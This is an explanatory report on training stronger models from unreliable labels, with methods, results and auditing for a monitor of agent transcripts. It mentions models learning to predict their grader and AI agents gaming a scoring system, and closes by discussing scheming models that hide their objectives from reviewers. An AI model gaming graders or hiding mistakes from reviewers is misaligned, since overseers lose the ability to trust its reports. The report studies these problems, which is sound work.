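These results come from particular tests of models without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves. But they suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to predict its grader's judgments, and copying a labeler is one case of this. More varied training tasks may not prevent it, because a model that predicts those judgments correctly earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended.

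## Which training methods get more out of unreliable labels?

Methods that only make the labels harder to fit have not helped much. Burns and colleagues tried stronger penalties on large weights, adapters, averaging the student's weights over training, and a loss designed for noisy labels. None clearly improved on plain training.

One likely reason is that such methods add no information about which labels are wrong. If the labeler marks every confident false report as honest, its labels are the same as if those reports were honest. The corrected losses for random noise use average error rates, so they can't identify systematic mistakes either. Telling the two cases apart requires a second source of evidence, which in the most successful methods is usually what the student model has already learned.

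### Changing the loss

The *auxiliary confidence loss* of Burns and colleagues adds the student's own answers to the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *f*_w) + α × CE(*f*, *f̂*)

CE is cross-entropy, *f* is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and *f*_w is the labeler's. *f̂* is the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

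This is the same as training the student towards a blended target, (1 − α)*f*_w + α*f̂*. Suppose the student gives a transcript a 90% chance of containing a false report, while the labeler gives it 20%. Plain training pulls the student's estimate towards 20%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pulls the estimate only from 90% towards 80%.

Once α passes one half, the target always favors the student's own answer, whatever the label is. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The labels therefore guide the student early on, and later training mostly strengthens the answers it already gives.

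A student could satisfy the second term by answering yes to everything. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each training batch fall above it. This suits their balanced datasets but not ordinary customer-service traffic. If 6% of transcripts contain a false report, the loss would treat at least 44 honest transcripts in every 100 as flagged. The threshold then has to match the real proportion of transcripts with false reports, and the weak labels give only an estimate of it. Burns and colleagues also got poor results from related confidence losses on very unbalanced data.

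With the smallest labeler and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by reducing how often the student copied the labeler's mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain training.

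The loss has had mixed results since then. EleutherAI's average improvement could have been luck, as noted earlier. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues tested the loss on three datasets with two labelers each. It beat plain training by 1.4 to 4.3 points in four of the six comparisons and made no difference in one. In the sixth, the student scored 3.7 points below plain training. This is the case mentioned earlier in which the student fell below its labeler on yes/no reading questions. The loss strengthens the student's early answers, so it does harm if those answers are poor, which may have happened here.

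Researchers have proposed many variants. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes one that adjusts the balance between the labeler and the student during training, and Xu and colleagues blend two forms of cross-entropy according to the labeler's confidence. None is a safe default. Lang and colleagues tested the original confidence loss against four alternatives in six comparisons, and each of the five beat the other four at least once.

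*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a regression problem, that blending a biased starting model with biased weak labels generally doesn't lead to the truth, however much data there is. For example, if the true score is 0 but the labeler's scores average 2 and the starting model's average 1, every blend of the two will average between 1 and 2.

### Choosing which labels to trust

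Another approach keeps the same loss but discards labels that are probably wrong. The simplest filter keeps only the labels the labeler is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5% to 20% and found that this helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a better filter, which they call a *neural trust function*. It estimates whether a label is correct from the labeler's activations:

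1. The labeler answers questions from a source dataset that has trusted labels, and each answer is marked right or wrong.
2. A small neural network learns to predict those marks. Its input is the labeler's last-layer activations at the final token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.
3. The labeler then labels the target dataset, which has no trusted labels. The network gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

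This adds little cost because the labeler computes the activations anyway. The table shows students' accuracy in percent when every filter kept the same number of labels:

| Labels kept | OLMo2-13B, general questions | Qwen3-14B, general questions | Qwen3-14B, chess | Llama-3.1-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Labeler most confident | 75.1 | 85.7 | 37.5 | 41.3 |
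| Two labelers agree | 76.7 | 85.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Highest trust scores | 80.9 | 87.1 | 44.1 | 51.1 |
| True labels instead | 81.2 | 87.0 | 39.9 | 51.7 |

The trust function did best in all four columns and roughly matched true labels in three. The maths result is especially useful because training on unfiltered labels had made that student worse. However, on AIME problems, filtering raised Qwen3-8B only from 26.0% to 26.6%, and in chess the OLMo2-13B student reached only 41.5%, compared with 54.5% with true labels.

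The results on general questions may overstate how well the method works. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. On three of the five target datasets, it separated right labels from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. On the other two, the AUROC was 0.85 and 0.76. Uzunoğlu and colleagues credit the good transfer to MMLU's size, but MMLU's large training file also contains questions from the three datasets with near-perfect scores, so the trust function may have been trained on some of the answers. On the other two datasets, 98% and 91% of the labels it kept were still correct.

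In chess, training on the filtered labels worked better than training on the true ones, mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. When the researchers replaced the labeler's moves on those puzzles with the official answers, Qwen3-14B scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the labeler's moves. The filter favoured easier puzzles, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, since random puzzles of matching difficulty gave only 35.9%. Some of the labeler's moves that differed from the official answers were also as good or better, according to a chess engine.

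The filter needs many examples to choose from. The chess labeler solved only 6.9% of puzzles, yet about 95% of the 50,000 labels the filter kept were correct. At a 6.9% success rate, the labeler would have to attempt about 690,000 puzzles to produce that many correct labels.

Trust functions also depend on the form of the task. One trained on chess did barely better than guessing when it scored answers to multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.56). A company couldn't assume that a trust function trained on exam questions would work on transcripts.

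A filter can also remove a whole category of examples. If the labeler gets every loyalty-points refund wrong, a good filter drops all of those transcripts, and the student has to generalise from other kinds of refund. If it can, this is still better than training on the wrong answers.

### Filtering by agreement

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to judge labels that can't be checked against trusted ones. The student model learns to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Some labelers are language models that judge a step using different background information. Others continue the reasoning from that step many times and check how often it reaches the known final answer.

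Chan and colleagues measure how much the labelers agree about a step and how much they agree about the 20 most similar steps. They sort the steps into four groups by whether agreement is high or low on each measure. They then choose training examples so that the four groups are about equally common, rather than training only on steps with high agreement on both measures, which tend to be easy. The method can also leave individual step labels out of the loss. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps.

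Like a vote, this filter misses mistakes that all the labelers share, since they will usually agree about similar steps too. The known final answers give some protection because they don't come from the labelers.

### Letting the student answer for itself

The selective training method of Lang and colleagues estimates whether the student needs the labeler, while a trust function estimates whether the labeler is right. The student first answers questions from a different dataset that has true labels, and learns to predict which of its answers are correct. This gives a score called P(IK), for "probability that I know".

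On the target data, the student trains on its own answer whenever P(IK) is above 0.8. For the remaining questions it uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of similar examples

If the labeler gives a 54% chance of a false report and similar transcripts average 10%, the new label is 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.496, just below 50%. But a weak label of 100% always stays at or above 90%, so this step only moves a label across 50% in close cases.

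The full method beat plain training by 2.5 to 5.4 points in all six comparisons. With the stronger labeler, removing the student's own answers lowered the score by 0.7 to 2.5 points and removing the adjustment lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7, so most of the benefit seems to come from the student's knowledge. But the method recovered only 15% of the gap on the yes/no reading questions with the weaker labeler, and all its results depend on true labels from a related task.

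### Students that label for other students

A student that is better than its labeler can become the labeler for a larger student. Burns and colleagues tried this in chess, with two intermediate-sized models between the first labeler and the final student. This helped the larger students, which learn poorly from a much smaller labeler. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling, where a large difference in size had not been the problem.

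Uzunoğlu and colleagues combined such a chain with their filter. Starting from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, each student labelled chess puzzles for the next larger one, up to Qwen3-14B:

| How Qwen3-14B got its labels | Unfiltered | Filtered by trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Through the chain | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added 1 point without the filter and 4.1 points with it. The filtered chain's gain was 2.1 points larger than the gain from training in a single step on filtered labels from the 8-billion-parameter model. Filtering matters more in a chain because each student would otherwise pass its mistakes on to the next. But each new labeler needs its own trust function, which requires more puzzles with known answers. Those puzzles could have been used to train the student directly, so the chain is most useful when known answers exist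 for one dataset and the student has to work on another.

### Rewriting the labels

Another method is to replace each label with a probability based on both the labeler's answer and the student's prediction. This adapts Dawid and Skene's two-step method to a single labeler by using the student's predictions in place of the other observers' answers.

Take 100 transcripts in which the agent sounds confident. From its own reading, the student gives each an 80% chance of containing a false report, but the labeler flags only 33 of them. We start by assuming that the labeler flags 80% of false reports and 5% of honest transcripts. For a transcript that it didn't flag, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a false report as

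(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.46

For a flagged transcript, the same calculation gives 0.98. The next step is to re-estimate the labeler's error rates from these probabilities. They imply about 63 false reports among the 100 transcripts, of which the labeler flagged about 32. It therefore seems to catch only 51% of the false reports that sound confident, and not the 80% we assumed. Repeating the two steps gives:

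| Round | Share of false reports the labeler is assumed to flag | Probability of a false report if it didn't flag the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 46% |
| 2 | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |

The values then barely change. All 67 unflagged transcripts start with the label "honest" and end up as probable false reports. On transcripts with a hesitant tone, where the labeler and the student mostly agree, the estimated error rate would stay low, and when they did disagree, the final label would usually match the labeler's.

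This kind of alternation is called *expectation–maximization*. An AI agent working for Wen and colleagues devised a version for choosing the better of two chatbot responses. It prompts the student for a preference six times, using three wordings and both orders of the responses. The labeler's estimated error rates depend on the labeler's confidence and on how consistent the student's six answers are. In each of two rounds, the student trains on the resulting probabilities, and its new predictions help to revise them. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

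The method depends on the student's starting judgement being right. If the student were wrong and only 33 of the 100 transcripts it was confident about contained a false report, the labeler could have been right about all 100, and the method would make 67 correct labels wrong. We can't tell from the labels alone whether the student or the labeler is mistaken.

### Weighting several labelers

When several people or models supply labels, some may be much more reliable than others. REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, learns how far to trust each one while it trains the student. It needs to know only who supplied each label. With *K* possible answers, it models the probability that annotator *i* gives label *y* as

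βᵢ × *P*(*y*) + (1 − βᵢ)/*K*

where *P*(*y*) is the student's own probability for that label. An annotator with βᵢ = 1 always answers as the student would, and one with βᵢ = 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the student and every βᵢ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose the student is 90% sure that a transcript is honest, and an annotator flags it. If β = 0.2, the formula gives the flag a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.42. Only 0.02 of that comes from the student's part of the formula, so the label affects the student about 5% as much as it would in ordinary training. If β = 0.9, it has about 64% of the ordinary effect. An annotator who often contradicts the student gets a low β and so has less influence.

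In the noisiest of the everyday-physics experiments described earlier, REALM raised the largest Flan-T5's score from 26.3% to 76.5%, almost as high as with correct labels. Two of the three simulated annotators were wrong 90% of the time, so most of the labels were wrong. REALM probably identified the reliable annotator because Flan-T5 could already answer enough physics questions correctly to agree with that annotator more often. With a model that had no such ability, REALM could have treated the other two as reliable instead.

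With real crowd workers and one label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized Flan-T5's accuracy at recognising personal attacks from 84.7% to 92.4%. When the researchers kept every worker's label, the model reached 93.5% with REALM, against 91.6% with labels combined by Dawid and Skene's method. They had deliberately chosen the 150 most reliable and 150 least reliable workers, which gave REALM large differences in reliability to use. On a set of emotion labels from raters who were about as reliable as each other, REALM made almost no difference.

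That last case is closer to a panel of leading language models, whose members tend to be about equally accurate and to make the same mistakes. REALM also gives each annotator a single reliability score, so it can't represent a labeler that is excellent on hotels and poor on loyalty points. A version with a separate score for each task helps only if someone has already sorted the examples into the right tasks.

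### Asking for more than one answer

A labeler allowed only one answer must guess when it is unsure. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-3.5 for every label that might apply. On three text-classification tasks, these lists contained the right label 14 to 27 percentage points more often than the model's single answers did.

A smaller student then learns which candidate is right. Suppose the company wants to know what a false report is about, and the labeler lists "refund" and "cancellation". The student's first target gives each 50%. After some training on other transcripts, the student may give "refund" 60%, "cancellation" 20% and "booking change" 20%. The method drops "booking change", which isn't on the labeler's list, and rescales the rest, so the new target is 75% refund and 25% cancellation.

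This works because the student can learn what a refund looks like from clearer examples. The list may also omit the right answer. If the answer the student rates most likely isn't on the list, the method leaves the example out unless the student becomes very confident in that answer, which then becomes the label.

When classifying questions by the kind of answer they call for, a student trained on single labels scored 81.0%. Training on lists of candidate labels raised this to 83.1% or 87.8%, depending on the wording of the prompt, but training on true labels gave 97.8%. On the other five tasks, the gains were between 0.5 and 3.9 points. The method helps little with yes/no labels, because a list of both possible answers carries no information.

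### Handing the search to AI agents

Finding a good method takes a lot of trial and error because there are many possible methods and their results are uneven. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, do the search. The labeler was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot response people prefer.

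In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with the best one. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents did better when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

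Several of the methods that they found draw on the student in different ways:

| Method | Evidence used besides the label itself | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and consistency search | A direction in the student's activations, and whether its preference holds when the responses swap places | 0.93 |
| Posterior relabelling | The student's preferences under several prompts | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Mainly whether examples that are similar in the student's activations have the same label | 0.75 |
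| Two-stage curriculum | The labeler's confidence | 0.68 |
| Learnability | How far the student's loss on an example falls during training | 0.62 |

The first of these trains a probe by contrast-consistent search and gives little weight to examples where the probe and the weak label disagree. After a round of ordinary training, it makes small random changes to the student's adapters and favours those that make the student's preferences more confident and more consistent. This second stage doesn't use the weak labels.

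The curriculum is a partial exception, since it relies only on the labeler's confidence. The student trains first on the more confident half of the labels, then on all of them with smaller steps. This lets the student learn the clearer pattern first without discarding the difficult examples, as a filter would.

The 0.97 overstates how far the agents outdid the researchers. The agents had much more working time and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen, so tests on new tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging maths solutions and code, changing only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other, which relied on the untrained student's answers, worked on maths but failed on code, where those answers were much weaker.

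Wen and colleagues then tried posterior relabelling with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's training systems, to predict which responses people find more helpful. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to elicit some of the model's knowledge, because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B, without reasoning first.

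## How many trusted labels are still needed, and how should they be used?

A small set of trusted labels can show whether a student or its labeler is right when they disagree, which the weak labels can't do. How many a company needs depends on how it uses them. Training can take thousands, but about 100 may be enough to test whether a student beats its labeler.

### Dividing a labelling budget

With a fixed budget, a company can buy a few trusted labels, many weak ones or a mixture. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how best to divide the money if a trusted label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. These prices only represent relative costs, since an expert's label on a difficult question could cost far more than $1.

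A small Qwen model supplied the weak labels for the student, Llama-3 8B. The student trained first on weak labels and then on a separate set of trusted ones, and each stage ended when the student stopped improving on held-out labels. The budget included the cost of the held-out labels but not the cost of the 8,000 true labels used to train the Qwen model, so a company that had to build its own labeler would pay more than these budgets.

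The best mixture depended on the budget:

- Up to $64, all the money should go on weak labels. Even 640 of them are too few for the student to learn all it can from them, and a dollar buys ten. Mallen and Belrose call this the quantity-dominant regime.
- From about $256 to $512, a mixture is best. The company can afford enough weak labels that more of them would add little, but not enough trusted labels to do without them.
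- From $1,024, in the quality-dominant regime, trusted labels alone are best.

The table gives the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions on reading and common sense. Most figures are uncertain by 1 to 3 points.

| Budget | Two-stage training | Same, with two worked examples in each prompt | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
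| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The last column gives weak labels as a share of all labels, not of the budget. With $257, a 90% share is about 1,220 weak labels and 135 trusted ones, and each group takes about half the budget. With $1,025, a 30% share is about 420 weak labels, which cost $42. The best mixture isn't sharply defined, though. A variant of the method reached the same 82% with $1,025 and 90% weak labels, spending about half the budget on them.

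After the weak stage, that variant bought trusted labels for the examples on which the student's probability was closest to 50%. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which could be luck, and it requires people to label examples in the middle of a training run. Putting worked examples in the prompt was cheaper and raised accuracy by as much as 5 points. It hardly mattered whether the labels on those examples were weak or trusted, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered much more.

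### What larger students and cheaper labels change

Larger students need fewer trusted labels. Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on exam questions with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 trusted labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's ability to answer the questions, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's ability. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels were not worth buying at any budget. Its earlier training in answering questions may have made this task unusually easy. Still, we would expect this pattern if the labels mostly bring out an ability that the student already has.

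Weak labels have also become much cheaper than a tenth of the price of trusted ones. In the cybersecurity project described at the start, 11,451 machine labels cost less than $0.70, or under a hundredth of a cent each. At that price, a company can have a model label everything and still spend nearly the whole budget on trusted labels. To check whether the weak stage helps, it can train a second student on the trusted labels alone. In Mallen and Belrose's tests, the price of weak labels had little effect on the overall pattern. Better weak labels made the mixed regime less pronounced, because the student could learn more from weak labels alone.

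These results cover only yes/no questions, and the answer keys weren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%. A monitor that must be more accurate than that might need more trusted labels to settle unusual cases, or it might need no more than usual if the student already represents the task clearly.

Later work studies which examples should get the most labeling effort. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) gives a small labeler a fixed total number of attempts at maths and programming problems, and in one version passes on only the correct answers. As training moves to smaller and harder parts of the data, each problem gets more attempts. If the labeler solves a hard problem on 10% of its attempts, one attempt at each of 10,000 such problems will solve about 10% of them, while ten attempts at each of 1,000 will solve about 65%. This method depends on a reliable way to recognise correct answers.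 *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a confidence test to decide which labels to buy, and limits the resulting loss of performance under a linear model.

### The most accurate labeler may be a poor choice

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that if the company has several candidate labelers, using the one that is most accurate on the trusted labels can be a mistake. The labeler should be chosen by the error that remains after the student has learned from its labels.

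Their simplest case is the student from the misfit theory, which keeps the part of the labeler's error that it can express and drops the rest. For such a student,

student's error = *A* + inherited part of the labeler's error

where each error is an average square. *A* is the error that the student would have if it trained on trusted labels, because it can't express the whole truth. The labeler's own error is the inherited part plus the dropped part, so the student's gain over its labeler is the dropped part minus *A*.

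Suppose the student can express only horizontal differences, and the truth is at (0, 0), so *A* is zero. Labeler 1 is at (2, 0) and has a squared error of 4. Labeler 2 is at (1, 3) and has a squared error of 10. Labeler 2 is less accurate but produces the better student, with a squared error of 1 instead of 4, because the student can't reproduce labeler 2's vertical error.

Mixing the two sets of labels can go wrong in the same way. The most accurate mixture gives labeler 1 a weight of 0.8 and labeler 2 a weight of 0.2. It lands at (1.8, 0.6), where its squared error is 3.6, lower than either labeler's. But the student inherits 3.24 of that, more than three times the error it would have had with labeler 2 alone. With several labelers, the student's error is

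*R*(*w*) = *A* + Σᵢⱼ *wᵢwⱼ* ⟨*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*⟩

where *wᵢ* is the weight on labeler *i*, the weights add up to 1, and *hᵢ* is the part of labeler *i*'s error that the student inherits. The labelers' full errors don't determine the *hᵢ*. Li and Cai show that weights chosen from the full errors can make the student's avoidable error worse than the best possible by any factor.

It is unclear how often this matters in practice. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a labeler's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. All their experiments are synthetic, and the theory assumes squared error and a student that learns linearly from fixed features. But they cite earlier experiments with language models in which the student's gain depended on how well the labeler and student complemented each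 other, as well as on the labeler's accuracy.

### Why more unlabelled data doesn't settle it

The company cannot find the best labeler just by comparing labels and students across millions of unlabelled transcripts. Li and Cai show this with two situations that look identical without trusted labels but require opposite decisions.

Each example has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each feature is +1 or −1 by an independent coin flip. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The two labelers give the scores

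labeler 1: 2*u* + *z* + *v*
labeler 2: −2*u* + *z* − *v*

and a student of each learns the same score without *v*. The true score is either ½*u* + *v* or the negative of that. Since the features are independent, squaring and adding the coefficients of a difference gives its average square. If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, labeler 1 is off by 1.5*u* + *z*, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student has the same error plus 1 for the missing *v*. The full results are:

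| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Labeler 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on labeler 1's labels increases the error if the first truth holds and reduces it if the second does. The best mixture gives labeler 1 five eighths of the weight in the first case and three eighths in the second. The examples, labels and trained students are the same in both cases, so analyzing them can't show which case the company is in. Giving each labeler half the weight is the safest choice, and it leaves the student's error 0.25 above the minimum in either case.

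### How many trusted labels the choice takes

The missing information is small. To choose the best mixture of *m* labelers, the company has to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown numbers, however many features the student has. With *n* randomly chosen trusted labels and plenty of unlabelled examples, Li and Cai's method has

expected extra error ≤ *v*² × (*m* − 1)/*n*

where *v*² is the largest average square of a trusted label for any kind of example. If the labels are +1 and −1, *v*² is 1. With three labelers and 200 trusted labels, the expected extra squared error is therefore at most 2/200 = 0.01. No method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the company knew the exact rules by which the labelers learned from the truth, it could need fewer trusted labels, but nobody knows such rules for language models.

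The closer a student's error is to its labeler's, the more trusted labels are needed to decide which to use. Halving the difference quadruples the number. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 110 trusted labels kept the chance of any wrong decision at 10% when all the comparisons were duplicates, whether there were 2 of them or 256. When the comparisons were independent, the number needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256. Adding near-copies of a labeler therefore requires almost no extra trusted labels, but it also adds little to choose from.

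Random sampling can miss a rare category. If loyalty-points refunds make up 0.5% of transcripts, 300 randomly chosen trusted labels have a 22% chance of including none. The company would then have no evidence about which labeler handles them best. If it knows the category matters, it can set aside some labels for it and weight the results by how common the category is.

At some point the company has enough trusted labels to stop using weak ones, as in Mallen and Belrose's quality-dominant regime. In Li and Cai's setting, choosing among labelers loses its advantage at roughly

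*n* ≈ σ²(*d* − *k*)/*R*

Here σ² is the noise in the trusted labels, *d* is the effective number of features the student would have to learn from them, *k* is the number of unknowns in the choice between labelers, and *R* is the avoidable error that remains with the best mixture. If σ² = 1, *d* = 100, *k* = 2 and *R* = 0.1, the point is at about 980 labels. It is higher for harder tasks and lower when the labelers are worse.

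In a linear theory, training on a mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per labeler and mixing their outputs. This isn't exactly true of a fine-tuned language model, but the company can still train a student on each labeler's output and use the trusted labels to compare the students rather than the labelers.

### Auditing the disagreements

After training a student, the company needs to know whether to deploy it instead of the labeler. Held-out weak labels are unsuitable for this test because a student can score well on them by copying the labeler. The company needs to check some transcripts by hand, and can use both models' answers to choose which ones.

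On a yes/no question, a transcript on which student and labeler agree can't favour either one, because they are both right or both wrong. On a transcript where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *D* be the share of transcripts on which they disagree, and *p* the share of those disagreements that the student wins. The student is right and the labeler wrong on a share *Dp* of all transcripts, and the reverse is true on a share *D*(1 − *p*). Subtracting gives

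accuracy gain = *Dp* − *D*(1 − *p*) = *D*(2*p* − 1)

The company can measure *D* without any trusted labels by running both models on fresh transcripts. Only *p* requires checking.

Suppose the two models disagree on 1,600 of 10,000 new transcripts, so *D* = 0.16. People check a random 100 of these and find the student right on 75. The estimated gain is 0.16 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08, or 8 points. The standard error of *p* is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 0.043, so *p* probably lies between 0.665 and 0.835. The gain is therefore roughly 5 to 11 points.

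If the company had instead checked 100 transcripts at random from the whole collection, only about 16 would have been disagreements, and the estimated gain would have ranged from about 0 to 16 points. It would have needed about 800 random checks to match the precision of the 100 targeted ones.

A small *D* can make checking unnecessary. If the models disagree on 1% of transcripts, their accuracies differ by at most 1 percentage point, so the company may as well choose the cheaper one.

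The audit measures only the difference between the two models' accuracies, so models that are 88% and 80% accurate could give the same result as models that are 58% and 50% accurate. To estimate the student's own accuracy, people also have to check some of the examples on which the models agree. If both models are right on 90.5% of those, the student's accuracy is 0.84 × 0.905 + 0.16 × 0.75, or 88%.

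Checkers shouldn't see which model gave which answer, and people who review a model's suggestions tend to shift their answers towards them, as an earlier section described. Using another language model as the checker is riskier. If it repeats the labeler's mistake on 30 of the 75 transcripts where the student was right and makes no other errors, the student will get 45 wins in 100 instead of 75, and an 8-point gain will look like a 1.6-point loss.

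Accuracy can also hide what the company cares about most. Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary transcripts, of which 600 contain a false report. The student flags 200 that the labeler doesn't, and the labeler flags 400 that the student doesn't. The company should check a sample from each group:

| | Transcripts | Share that really contain a false report | Effect of switching to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
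| Only the student flags it | 200 | 60% | 120 more found, 80 more false alarms |
| Only the labeler flags it | 400 | 10% | 40 more missed, 360 fewer false alarms |

The student finds 80 more false reports than the labeler and raises 280 fewer false alarms. The 3.6-point gain in accuracy doesn't show that the student improved on both counts. If only 10% of its extra flags had been correct, it would have missed 20 more false reports than the labeler and still been 1.6 points more accurate.

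With more than two possible answers, the student and the labeler can disagree and both be wrong. The gain is then *D* times the difference between the share of disagreements where the student is right and the share where the labeler is right.

Finally, the company should keep the audit separate from the choice of student. If it audits 20 versions on the same trusted labels and picks the best, it will be choosing partly on luck. It can widen the margin of error to allow for this, as Li and Cai do, with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of labelers. A simpler option is to audit the winner on 100 fresh trusted labels.

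### Correcting an estimate with a few trusted labels

Sometimes the company wants a total and doesn't need each label to be right. It may want to know what share of 100,000 transcripts contain false reports. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a model's labels on every example with trusted labels on a few:

estimate = average model label on all examples + average of (trusted label − model label) on the checked examples

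Suppose the student flags 52% of the 100,000 transcripts. On a random sample of 500, it flags 53% and people flag 49%. Subtracting that 4-point difference from 52% gives an estimate of 48%. This estimate is unbiased whatever pattern the student's errors follow, as long as the checked examples are a random sample of the whole collection.

If the student is wrong on 12% of transcripts, the margin of error is about 3.0 points, compared with 4.4 points for the 500 trusted labels alone. Matching that precision with trusted labels alone would take about 1,050 of them. With an 80% accurate labeler whose errors fall equally in both directions, the estimate would be as precise as one from 625 trusted labels. Below 75% accuracy, using the model's labels would make this estimate worse than ignoring them, unless the company gave them less weight. A student that is more accurate than its labeler therefore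 reduces the number of trusted labels needed here as well.

The disagreement audit follows the same principle, since it gets *D* from unlabelled data and needs trusted labels only for *p*. Li and Cai use a similar correction in their method for choosing labelers.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for an unreliable judge by including its rates of correct and false flags in the estimate. In the simplest such calculation, if the labeler that catches 65% of false reports and flags 5% of honest transcripts flags 35% of a new collection, the true share of false reports must be (0.35 − 0.05)/(0.65 − 0.05), or 50%. This works only while the labeler's rates stay the same. If agents start to sound more confident and the labeler now catches only 45% of their false reports, it will flag 25% of the same collection, and the company will calculate a share of 33% instead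 of 50%. The method therefore has a version with separate rates for different kinds of output, but someone still has to keep checking those rates.

### When nobody can supply a trusted label

The company can always look up a refund in its database, but some questions have no such record, and even experts can't be relied on to answer them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, discuss such questions in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan for AI agents to do more and more of the research on making later models safe. At each stage, people and agents estimate the probability that the next model is *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

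That estimate depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people judge with systematic errors. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. People's answers to such questions are weak labels with patterned errors. Collecting more of these labels doesn't remove the errors, and an audit based on them would score a student higher for making the same errors.

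Training on human approval can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes the kinds of mistake they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The work has improved, but reviewers will catch only about 9 of the remaining 26 mistakes, or 35%, down from 74%.

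Pieces of evidence can also fail together. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are worthless if it is false, the chance is still about 2%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of these hidden dependencies than human research, since the agents share weights and training data.

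Some of these questions have a true answer that is too dangerous to observe. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, researchers can't safely test whether a new model would cause a disaster by giving it the chance to cause one, whereas they can test whether it writes better code by letting it write code.

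Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, neither of which is ready. One is to train agents on related tasks that have reliable labels and hope the skill carries over, but researchers can't measure whether it does without trusted labels for the real task. The other is *scalable oversight*, which breaks a question into parts that people can judge more reliably, for instance through a debate between two AI systems. Some parts will still need difficult judgements, and current methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated.

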